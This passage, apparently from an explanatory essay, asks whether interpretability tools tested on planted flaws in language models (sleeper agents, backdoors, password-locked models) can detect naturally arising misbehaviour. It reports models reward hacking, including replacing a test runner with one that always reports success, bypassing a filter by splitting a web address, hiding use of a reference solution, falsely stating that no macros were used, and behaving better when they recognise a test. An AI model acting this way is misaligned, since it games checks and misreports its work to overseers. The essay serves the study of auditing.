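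Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write such prompts. It often named AI researchers for the MASK prompts but rarely for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so its answers are only weak evidence of what it assumed while playing the agent.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Alibaba's Qwen, it claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it drop the claim. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The researchers think the Qwen instruction had probably changed the model's belief about its own identity. If so, its false answer was honest, though it looks like a lie because Gemini normally gives its real name.

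Wrong labels would distort any trial of a detector. Suppose half the answers labelled deceptive are really fiction or honest mistakes. A perfect detector of strategic deception would then appear to miss half its targets, while a tool that only recognised fiction might score quite well.

### Are there ways around the labelling problem?

Smith and colleagues consider five possible solutions and judge each to be useful but insufficient:

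- Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to know what the model believes, and it is unclear whether fiction counts.
- They could take the label from the model's written reasoning. A model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt. However, this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, and a detector might learn only to recognise deceptive wording.
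- They could plant deception by fine-tuning. Training on examples may produce only a reflex, and synthetic documents don't always implant the intended belief. If the model also learns to hide the belief, it becomes harder to check that the belief is there.
- They could study deception that occurs naturally, for instance in models that carry out long tasks and whose actions can contradict their words. But such cases have more possible innocent explanations, and the models of 2025 may not have deceived strategically in these settings at all.
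- They could train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. It might, but testing this requires the examples that are missing.

Smith and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about studying natural cases. To decide how to label a behaviour, they recommend changing the situation slightly and checking whether the behaviour changes as the proposed explanation predicts. Suppose a dog whines as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned that whining gets the door opened and isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

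### What comes closest to cutting a network open?

To study a behaviour nobody planted, researchers can change a prompt one word at a time, run each version many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. This shows which parts of the prompt the behaviour depends on, but researchers have to look at the training data to find out how the model came to depend on them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language when the prompt was entirely in English.

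The researchers investigated it with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), an activation-reading tool built from two copies of the model. One copy turns a list of activations *h* into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, giving *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The usual score is

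share explained = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activations)

The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description that helps rebuild the activations must contain some information about them. But the training doesn't directly reward truth, and the descriptions often include invented details.

In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same early signs in four other conversations, each with a different language.

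The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" language, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

Finding those examples is perhaps the nearest equivalent to breaking a part open along the crack, because the evidence doesn't depend on the tool. It is less conclusive than a fracture surface, though. Faulty examples of the right kind are a plausible cause of the behaviour, but retraining the model without them would test this more directly. Outsiders usually can't do either check because they lack the training data.

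### A trial on ordinary conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by studying odd behaviour that anyone can see in a model's answers. They run experiments to find what in the prompt causes the behaviour, then check whether activation-reading tools help to predict the results of those experiments.

Their automated procedure, CHIVE, has four steps:

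1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, taken mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a given answer shows the behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collect 30 new answers each time, and measure how the rate of the behaviour changes.
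4. Have a separate judge check how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard weak cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", then adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers.

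When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma's errors fell to 1 answer in 30. Renaming just one of them also removed most of the errors. With "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong in about 57 percent of answers. The rest of the script made no difference, and even with a comment explaining what the parameters did, the error rate was about 73 percent. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggest, although it often worked through the arithmetic correctly in the same answer.

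Karvonen and colleagues then turned these experiments into a test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the rate of a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or by at most 15 (false claims). After they removed claims with vague causes, results that did not repeat, or edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims remained for Gemma.

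An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the comparison runs, it could also use one tool, either an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times. The agent could read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, since that would have amounted to running the experiment.

The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Each column is a different model acting as the agent.

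| Information available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Conversation and NLA | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers allowed more tool calls, read more positions in the text, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but none of these changes helped. The tools also did not help on a second, smaller model, Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of 4,433 claims without the quality checks.

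### Why didn't the tools help?

With Opus 4.8 as the agent, the tools reversed its answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, but the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. The NLA mostly moved the agent towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. The agent's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect, and fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had one. Raising the threshold in a metal inspection similarly gives fewer false alarms and more missed flaws, without improving the instrument.

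In an earlier run, the NLA's descriptions led the agent to correct a wrong guess. A user had pasted code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and Gemma misidentified one odd expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The agent first attributed this mistake to the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation but never decompilers, which suggested a memorised association, and the agent switched to that explanation. Gemma made the same mistake when given the expression alone, which showed that the change was correct.

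In another case the NLA misled the agent. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers. The agent wrongly concluded that changing the default setting would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had narrowly favoured the right answer.

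Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools reveal what a model represents but seldom what causes what. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. But the agent could already get nearly all of that information from the conversation, and adding the hints to its estimate raised the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points.

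This could explain the contrast with planted quirks, where the same kinds of tools had helped. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces even on unrelated text, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is in the prompt itself, so an auditor would expect to find activations that represent "maximum" and "minimum". Finding them wouldn't show that these names override the arithmetic, which is what the auditor needs to know.

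The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the task changed along with the flaw. In an auditing game, the agent has to find an unknown behaviour. Here it already knew the behaviour, had an example of it, and had to predict the effect of an edit. The tools might do equally badly at that task on planted quirks, and they might do better at finding natural behaviour that nobody has described yet. Three of the four notch comparisons on the 727 had a similar weakness, because the joint changed as well as the flaw.

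Predictions from the conversation alone were also fairly good, which left less room for a tool to help. This is probably not the whole reason. In a version with a reasoning model, the researchers kept only the claims the agent had been unsure about. The AUROC without tools fell from 87 to 78 percent, and the tools still added nothing.

Most of the behaviours were also ordinary mistakes, and researchers could find the cause of each by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues accept that interpretability tools are most valuable where no such experiment is possible. They reasonably treat the result as a bad sign for those harder cases, although a tool that explains coding errors badly could in principle still be good at detecting concealed beliefs.

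Training on natural behaviour worked better. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, its predictions were about as good as those of Opus 4.8 reading the conversation. But Llama, trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. So Qwen had probably learned general facts about how it behaves rather than using any special access to its own activations.

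### Misalignment that grows out of cheating

Some flaws fall between planted quirks and fully natural behaviour because they develop from something researchers planted. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can fail it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat in this way on real coding tasks from the company's training. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the model then also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

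The researchers had told the model about the cheats, in synthetic documents or in the prompt, but had not trained it on examples of the wider misbehaviour. This resembles growing a fatigue crack from a starter notch, except that the technician later removes the notch, while the model keeps whatever it learned from the documents.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models because outsiders can't examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's training. They used two OLMo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. All four learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt contained hints, even though it also told them not to cheat. When the researchers used about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of hints, only the OLMo models learned to cheat.

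The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one training run, the smaller OLMo model misbehaved in 65 percent of trials on the "Frame Colleague" test but in 2.5 percent on a standard set of questions. A second run, which differed only in its random starting conditions, gave 39 percent on the same test. Two of the four models also became more misaligned from the documents alone, before they had any chance to cheat. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from the planted documents and not from the cheating.

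Golechha and colleagues also found that when they penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, it still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task. Anyone who used that reasoning to label the answers would have marked the cheating as honest.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating, and let the models discover the cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It even swapped the program that ran the tests for a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more often on tasks unlike those in training.

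However, they showed almost no other misbehaviour. Their scores on the six tests from the Anthropic study stayed about the same and were close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training. Both models were capable of becoming misaligned, since they did when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, and that without them a model may learn only a collection of tricks. They also admit that their training may have been too short or too weak, and their tasks were probably less realistic than Anthropic's.

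Even this version is only partly natural, because the researchers chose and ordered the tasks in ways that encouraged cheating. It belongs at the second level of Hubinger and his co-authors' proposed scale, where the behaviour appears by itself in a set-up that makes it likely.

Both teams identified the misbehaviour from test results and written answers, so their experiments don't show whether an activation-reading tool would have found it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports signals in the activations that agree with an outside judge. But it tests them on models that learned reward hacking through fine-tuning, so the doubts about planted flaws apply here too.

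### Backdoors that nobody put there

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, provide an older example. To check one for a backdoor, researchers can search for a small patch that, when pasted on, moves almost any picture into one particular category. An unusually small patch suggests that someone trained the classifier to respond to it. But the search can also find such patches in classifiers that nobody has tampered with. Ordinary training can create this weakness if one visual feature is a very strong clue to a category, because a patch that resembles the feature may then outweigh the rest of the picture.

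These weaknesses are completely natural, and the search finds them without any earlier sign of trouble. Finding one is a false alarm if the inspector wants to know whether someone planted a backdoor, but a correct detection if the inspector wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the classifier. The search works by changing pictures and watching the output, so its success is weak evidence of how well tools that read the activations of language models work.

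### Misbehaviour in production models

Developers have begun to use interpretability tools on their own commercial models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes the most extensive use among these cases. The company trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, several emotions and other concerns, and ran them on every transcript during most of the later training. A Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read the most worrying ones. Another Claude model then used an NLA to examine those transcripts and misbehaviour found in other ways.

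The behaviour in the table below arose without anyone planting it, although the first two cases occurred in test scenarios.

| What the model did | How Anthropic noticed | What the NLA's descriptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Split up a web address to get past a filter, after its instructions had forbidden internet access | Automated test of behaviour | Called the step a trick to bypass the filter |
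| Described an image that was missing from the prompt | Automated test of behaviour | Described the answer as fabricated |
| Used a reference solution it had found in the project's history, and didn't mention this in its report | Probe for boredom | Referred to making the choice look like good engineering |
| Ended an "exhaustive" search after one attempt | Probe for violating instructions | Referred to running out of tokens, though 2.43 million remained |

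In the first two cases, the internal tools only helped to explain known misbehaviour. In the other two, a probe flagged the transcript. The reward hacking was found partly by luck, since Anthropic had built that probe to detect boredom. The model's written reasoning also showed that it had recognised a graded task and decided to use the solution, so a monitor that reads text might have caught it too.

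These selected examples don't give a detection rate. When technicians took the 727's joints apart, they also found the cracks that the inspections had missed. No comparable search has shown how many cases of misbehaviour Anthropic's probes missed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report similar cases from earlier models. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, a motive the model had not written anywhere. The NLA therefore added evidence about the motive to a violation that was already visible in the code.

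A behavioural test found a problem in Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA suggested a cause. The testers had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on it. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this explanation. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, a distinction that Smith and colleagues find hard to draw.

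Internal tools are most useful when a model's text gives no sign of the problem. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's descriptions suggested that it suspected the scenario was staged. Nobody can check this belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. The NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track suspicion on average, but it doesn't confirm any single description.

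Karvonen and colleagues question whether the NLA was needed to find the causes it is credited with finding. They took four of its published successes, including the foreign-language answers and the rigged calculation, and described only the behaviour to two Claude models older than the study. They asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. A tool can also be useful for choosing between guesses, but the tools didn't help in the trial on ordinary conversations, which tested something close to that.

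False alarms are another difficulty. In one test, an investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining that limited its autonomy. It calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything. The NLA's descriptions of the same passage included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns that the NLA may have picked up the conversation's subject, autonomy and resistance, rather than an intention. Anthropic's behavioural tests found no corresponding sabotage, but they can't show whether the model had considered it.

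## What can be concluded when a tool finds, or misses, a planted flaw?

Researchers have few confirmed natural flaws on which to test their tools, so they have to argue from results on planted ones. Whether the argument works depends partly on what the planted flaw is for. In *Three types of model organism* (2026), Francis Rhys Ward sorts model organisms by purpose:

- Worst-case model organisms make a problem as hard as possible in order to stress-test a safety method. Ward's examples include sleeper agents, models that hide an ability until they see a password, and the AuditBench models.
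- Natural model organisms show how a failure could plausibly arise in realistic training. Researchers change the training in a way that a developer might, for instance by rewarding written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, and observe the effects.
- Constructed model organisms are attempts to build the worrying system itself, by any method that works. One team trained a model on a specification for scheming, which no developer would do in normal training.

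"Natural" here describes the change to the training. Researchers still choose that change to see what failure it causes, so the flaws in these models fall between planted and fully natural ones.

Readers of Ward's post found the worst-case and constructed types hard to tell apart. Ward replied that a worst-case model has to be at least as difficult as the real problem but needn't resemble it, whereas a constructed model should behave like the real thing, even if it isn't difficult.

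### The worst-case argument

If a tool finds a planted flaw that is at least as hard to find as the natural one, it should find the natural one too. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the two flaws to be alike.

If ultrasound detects a crack in a metal part under compression, inspectors can infer that it will probably detect the same crack when the load is gone. Only the load has changed, and engineers know that compression usually weakens the echo.

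Ward describes the equivalent claim for networks as a hope that bad behaviour is strictly harder to prevent in the model organism than in the real model. One commenter called hope a bad way to think about security, arguing that a model organism can demonstrate that a failure exists but can never prove that one doesn't. Ward replied that researchers should have good reason to believe the test is harder, and that nobody was proposing to rely on hope alone.

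The reply is fair, but researchers still have to find that good reason separately for each tool.

### Harder for which tool?

Safety training failed to remove the backdoor from the largest sleeper agents, but a probe built from two short texts detected sleeper agents almost perfectly. The difficulty of a planted flaw may therefore depend on the method being tested.

The AuditBench models show something similar. Their developers trained them not to confess, which makes them harder to question but doesn't directly target what their activations reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or altering activations raised an agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession.

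These kinds of difficulty are partly connected. The activation tools reduced the agent's success rate in models with the stronger training against confession. That training may also have obscured something inside the network, or the agent may no longer have been able to confirm a clue by talking to the model.

Whether a tool finds a planted flaw can also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues audited medical models with planted biases, an agent without internal tools did better on models that mentioned the patient's group more often in their reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Training a model not to mention the group would probably make the bias harder for this agent to find, but it might not make the activations any harder to read.

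A planted flaw can be easier to overcome than a natural one even when it is meant to be a worst case. Ward lists password-locked models as a worst case for methods that recover hidden abilities. But in the discussion of *Narrow finetuning is different*, a researcher who had worked on such models guessed that their results underestimate the number of training examples needed by a factor of 2 to 10. If so, training recovers a password-locked ability more easily than a naturally hidden one, and these models are not a worst case for that method.

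Researchers can try to make a planted flaw harder to find by training the model against the particular tool. This helped only a little when Minder and colleagues used it to suppress the traces of fine-tuning, and stronger training of this kind might also weaken the flaw itself. If the training works and the tool still finds the flaw, it seems reasonable to infer that the tool would also find flaws that arise by accident, because ordinary training does not reward hiding them from it. The inference is weaker for a capable model that conceals a goal on purpose, since that model might hide the goal better than the researchers hid the flaw.

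### Testing one thing at a time

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defends a more limited use of model organisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out his team's approach, recommends starting open-ended research in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks worth studying from several points of view, such as reward hacking in a deployed model. The team excludes constructed model organisms from these settings because researchers can too easily end up studying odd features that exist nowhere else.

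The team does accept planted flaws for specific questions. If the aim is to identify hidden goals in future systems, the team thinks a sensible test is to plant a goal and have people who don't know what it is try to find it.

A critic argued in *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* that this focus undervalues planted flaws. They said problems in current models could be a poor guide to problems in future systems, which may be aware of their situation and scheme against their developers.

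The critic's example was prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of a model's answer. This may work today because models don't check for it. Researchers could plant knowledge of prefilling in a model and test whether it still works. The result might be the opposite of that in ordinary models, and the critic thought it would be more informative about future models.

Nanda replied that he was happy with a model organism designed to test one very specific thing that researchers expect to see in future models. He doubted that exploring such a model freely would reveal anything useful. He much preferred to use a real model when one already showed a good approximation of the eventual problem. The critic largely agreed about exploration but still wanted more work on methods to use model organisms.

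Their compromise fits the evidence on planting methods. In the prefilling experiment, researchers could compare two models that differ mainly in whether they contain knowledge of the technique, and side effects of planting would matter less if both models had them. But someone who studies only one model with a planted flaw and finds a striking pattern in its activations can't easily tell whether the pattern comes from the flaw or from the planting.

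### How much should a hit or a miss change our minds?

Suppose we want to know whether a tool works on natural flaws, and we can test it only on a planted one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the result:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the tool works on natural flaws) / P(result if it doesn't)

The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 50 percent chance that the tool works on natural flaws.

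| Planted flaw | Chance of a hit if the tool works on natural flaws | Chance of a hit if it doesn't | Chance that it works, after a hit | Chance that it works, after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than natural flaws, because planting left a trace | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Similar to natural flaws | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Harder than natural flaws | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

When planting a flaw leaves an obvious trace, a hit is little evidence that the tool works on natural flaws, because a tool that is useless on them would probably find the planted one too. A miss is much more informative, since a good tool should find something so easy. When the planted flaw is harder to find than natural ones, a hit is strong evidence that the tool works, and a miss is weaker evidence against it.

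To interpret the result, we need some idea of which row applies. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which way of planting and concealing a behaviour best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models. The first row is probably the closest for narrow fine-tuning on documents, given the traces described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

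More tests of the same kind may not help much. Ten independent hits on the easy flaws would raise the estimate from 50 to about 85 percent. But if researchers planted all ten flaws in the same way, a single trace left by that method could explain every hit, and the estimate should stay much closer to the 54 percent reached after one hit.

### What did the tool respond to?

A tool can also detect a planted flaw for the wrong reason. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published deception probes on answers that resemble deception but aren't meant to deceive anyone. In these answers, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game in which only wrong answers count, speaking as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, translating someone else's lie, or reciting a lie like an actor in rehearsal. The probes often flagged these answers as deceptive. They could therefore do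 well on a planted liar by responding to falsehood or a theatrical tone, and then raise false alarms on harmless conversations.

Gupta and colleagues recommend negative controls, cases that share the flaw's surface features but not the flaw itself. For a model trained on documents about a hidden objective, a suitable control might be a model without the objective, trained on equally many documents about the same subject. If the tool reports an objective in both models, it is probably detecting the subject rather than the objective.

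They also distinguish between claims about what a misbehaving model does, what effects this has, and why it happens. The last kind requires experiments that change the supposed cause and rule out other explanations. A similar distinction is useful for tools. Explaining a result by saying "the tool reads hidden objectives" needs much more evidence than reporting that "the tool identified 59 percent of these planted behaviours".

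Some apparent errors may be correct findings. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in their base model without first removing its existing oddities. An agent that reported one of these oddities would have found a natural flaw, but the scoring would count the report as wrong because it didn't match the planted behaviour.

### Why might a tool miss?

The planted flaw may barely be present. Before trying their own auditing method on 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models, Kane and colleagues set two conditions. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and it had to do so more often than ordinary Qwen, with the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

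Only seven of the 13 models passed this check, and the method worked on all seven. Without it, failures on the other six could have counted against the method even where there was little to find. But the check also removed the faintest flaws, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the method would find behaviour that appears on, say, 5 percent of relevant prompts. Similarly, testing a metal inspector only on large cracks doesn't show whether they would find small ones.

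In other cases, the tool provides a good clue and the agent fails to follow it up. One AuditBench model writes programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the planted behaviour. The agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheat. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue raw text, they never did.

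Such failures count against the combination of tool and agent. They matter if the same agent will do the real inspections, but they aren't a reason to discard the tool, because a more capable agent might use it properly.

Once researchers have excluded these explanations, they can firmly conclude from a miss that there is at least one flaw of this type that the tool can't reliably find. This is true even if no natural flaw resembles the planted one. The Department of Defense's handbook similarly calls for finding the largest crack an inspection can miss, though a crack's size at least indicates how serious the miss is.

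### Can agreement replace natural examples?

Ward suggests building the same kind of system in several independent ways. If a behaviour appears in all the resulting models, researchers can be more confident that a real system would show it too. The same reasoning could apply to tools, so that finding flaws planted in many different ways would count for more than finding flaws of one type.

Suppose we use results from *k* planting methods to predict how well a tool will do on natural flaws. We can write the error of the average as

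error = *b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ)/*k*

where *b* is the part of the error that all the methods share and each *e* is specific to one method. If the specific errors are independent and have the same spread *s*, their average has a spread of *s*/√*k*. Going from one method to four halves it. The shared error *b* stays the same however many methods we add.

*b* could be large for current planted flaws. Most of them come from fine-tuning at the end of training, often on text written by a language model, and researchers have used only a handful of base models. Szablewski and colleagues made unusually varied models, but even these covered only three behaviours and two base models.

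The activation oracle did much worse on their distilled models, which never saw the original training text. The researchers suspect that the text's unnatural style was helping the tool. If so, consistent results across the directly trained models would have hidden the problem, because those models were all trained on that text.

Metal inspection provides a clearer example. In the Iowa State experiments, every real crack in titanium gave a weaker signal than the one calculated for a notch of zero width. Testing more notches could not have revealed this, because the faces of the notches didn't touch.

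Biologists have similar trouble with mice bred to develop human diseases. According to *on model organisms 1*, mouse models of cancer typically develop tumours while young and healthy, often because of a change to one gene. Human cancers often occur in old people with weak immune systems and vary much more. A treatment could succeed in many such strains and still fail in patients because all the mice were young. The post puts AuditBench and the sleeper agents in the same category as these mice, and expresses doubt that they are very representative of a model that became deceptive naturally.

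Comparing results across planting methods is still useful, because agreement rules out the peculiarities of any single method and disagreement shows that a result depends on how the flaw was planted. So far, researchers have mostly found disagreement, as Szablewski and colleagues did.

### Is a transfer function possible for networks?

Engineers can build a transfer function from notches to cracks because both obey the same known physics, share a measure of size, and are available for testing. Planted and natural flaws in neural networks meet the first condition only partly and the other two much less.

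The calculations inside a network are known exactly, unlike the contacts inside a crack. But no theory yet predicts a tool's output from the way a flaw got into the network. An engineer can calculate how an eddy-current signal changes when a notch becomes narrower, but nobody can yet calculate how a lens reading changes when a habit comes from years of varied training data instead of a few thousand documents.

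A correlation measured on one flaw can't be assumed to hold for another. In the medical models that Wang and colleagues built, less damage was associated with clearer readings for the race bias but fainter readings for the gender bias, so a correction fitted to one could go in the wrong direction for the other.

The size of a flaw in a neural network is also hard to measure. The best candidate for a measure is the expression rate, which is how often the model shows the flawed behaviour on relevant prompts. Research on backdoors has a similar measure, the attack success rate, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme, has a section on detecting backdoors for which this rate is low. But an inspection tool can give very different readings for two models with the same planted behaviour and nearly equal expression rates. To measure the rate,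 researchers also need to know which prompts are relevant, and they may not know this until they have found the flaw.

The measurement can also be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers using different language models as judges and slightly different rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Errors this large would distort any curve based on expression rate, much as errors in crack size distort corrections in metal inspection.

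The third condition is the hardest to meet because researchers often can't establish that a model intended to deceive, whereas a technician can confirm a crack by breaking the part open. A model's visible habits are easier to confirm, and Karvonen and colleagues collected many. However, they tested their tools on a different task from the one used in most audits of planted flaws, so nobody can pair the two sets of results to fit a conversion from planted to natural flaws.

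The guessed factor of 2 to 10 for password-locked models is the closest thing this field has to a knockdown factor. But it came from a toy experiment in which researchers planted both of the behaviours they compared. The researcher who made the guess wished the experiment had been richer, and warned that the number of examples needed will change a lot as models grow. The factor applies to recovering a hidden ability through training, so it can't be used to correct the results of a tool that reads activations.

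Unlike a metal part, a network can be copied exactly, so researchers can test the copy in any way they like and still have the original. With enough money, they can also repeat something close to a developer's whole training process. These are good conditions for comparing planted and natural flaws, but that comparison is still missing.

### Networks can react to inspection

A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. This problem does not arise with cracks, although their signals can change with load or age.

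According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found this direction by comparing just one pair of prompts.

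The 8 percent may not be the true rate in normal use, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test and altering activations can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness.

Reactions of this kind make a detection rate a less reliable guide to how well a tool will work in service. A probability of detection (POD) curve assumes that inspectors will meet the same kind of flaw in service as in the trial. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, a test of its behaviour can miss a flaw that appears constantly in use. Tools that read activations may be less vulnerable, because they can work even when the model doesn't misbehave. But if the flaw is inactive during the test, the activations may contain less evidence of it.

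Planted flaws seldom include this reaction. Most AuditBench behaviours depend on the subject or the user, and the models that underperform without a password don't need to detect that they are being tested. One exception is the model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which is meant to recognise tests without saying so. The paper asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The oracle is given activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network, and is asked the question with the two options in both orders in case it favours the last one.

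Nanda recommends this kind of specific test. But the developers planted the awareness with synthetic documents, so it could be more prominent in the activations than awareness that developed naturally.

The researcher who guessed the factor of 2 to 10 raised a related concern about experiments that use documents to tell a model about its situation. The experimenters choose which facts to make prominent, and a model for which other facts were equally prominent might behave differently. Making the chosen facts unusually prominent may be acceptable in itself, because future models will probably recall such facts easily anyway.
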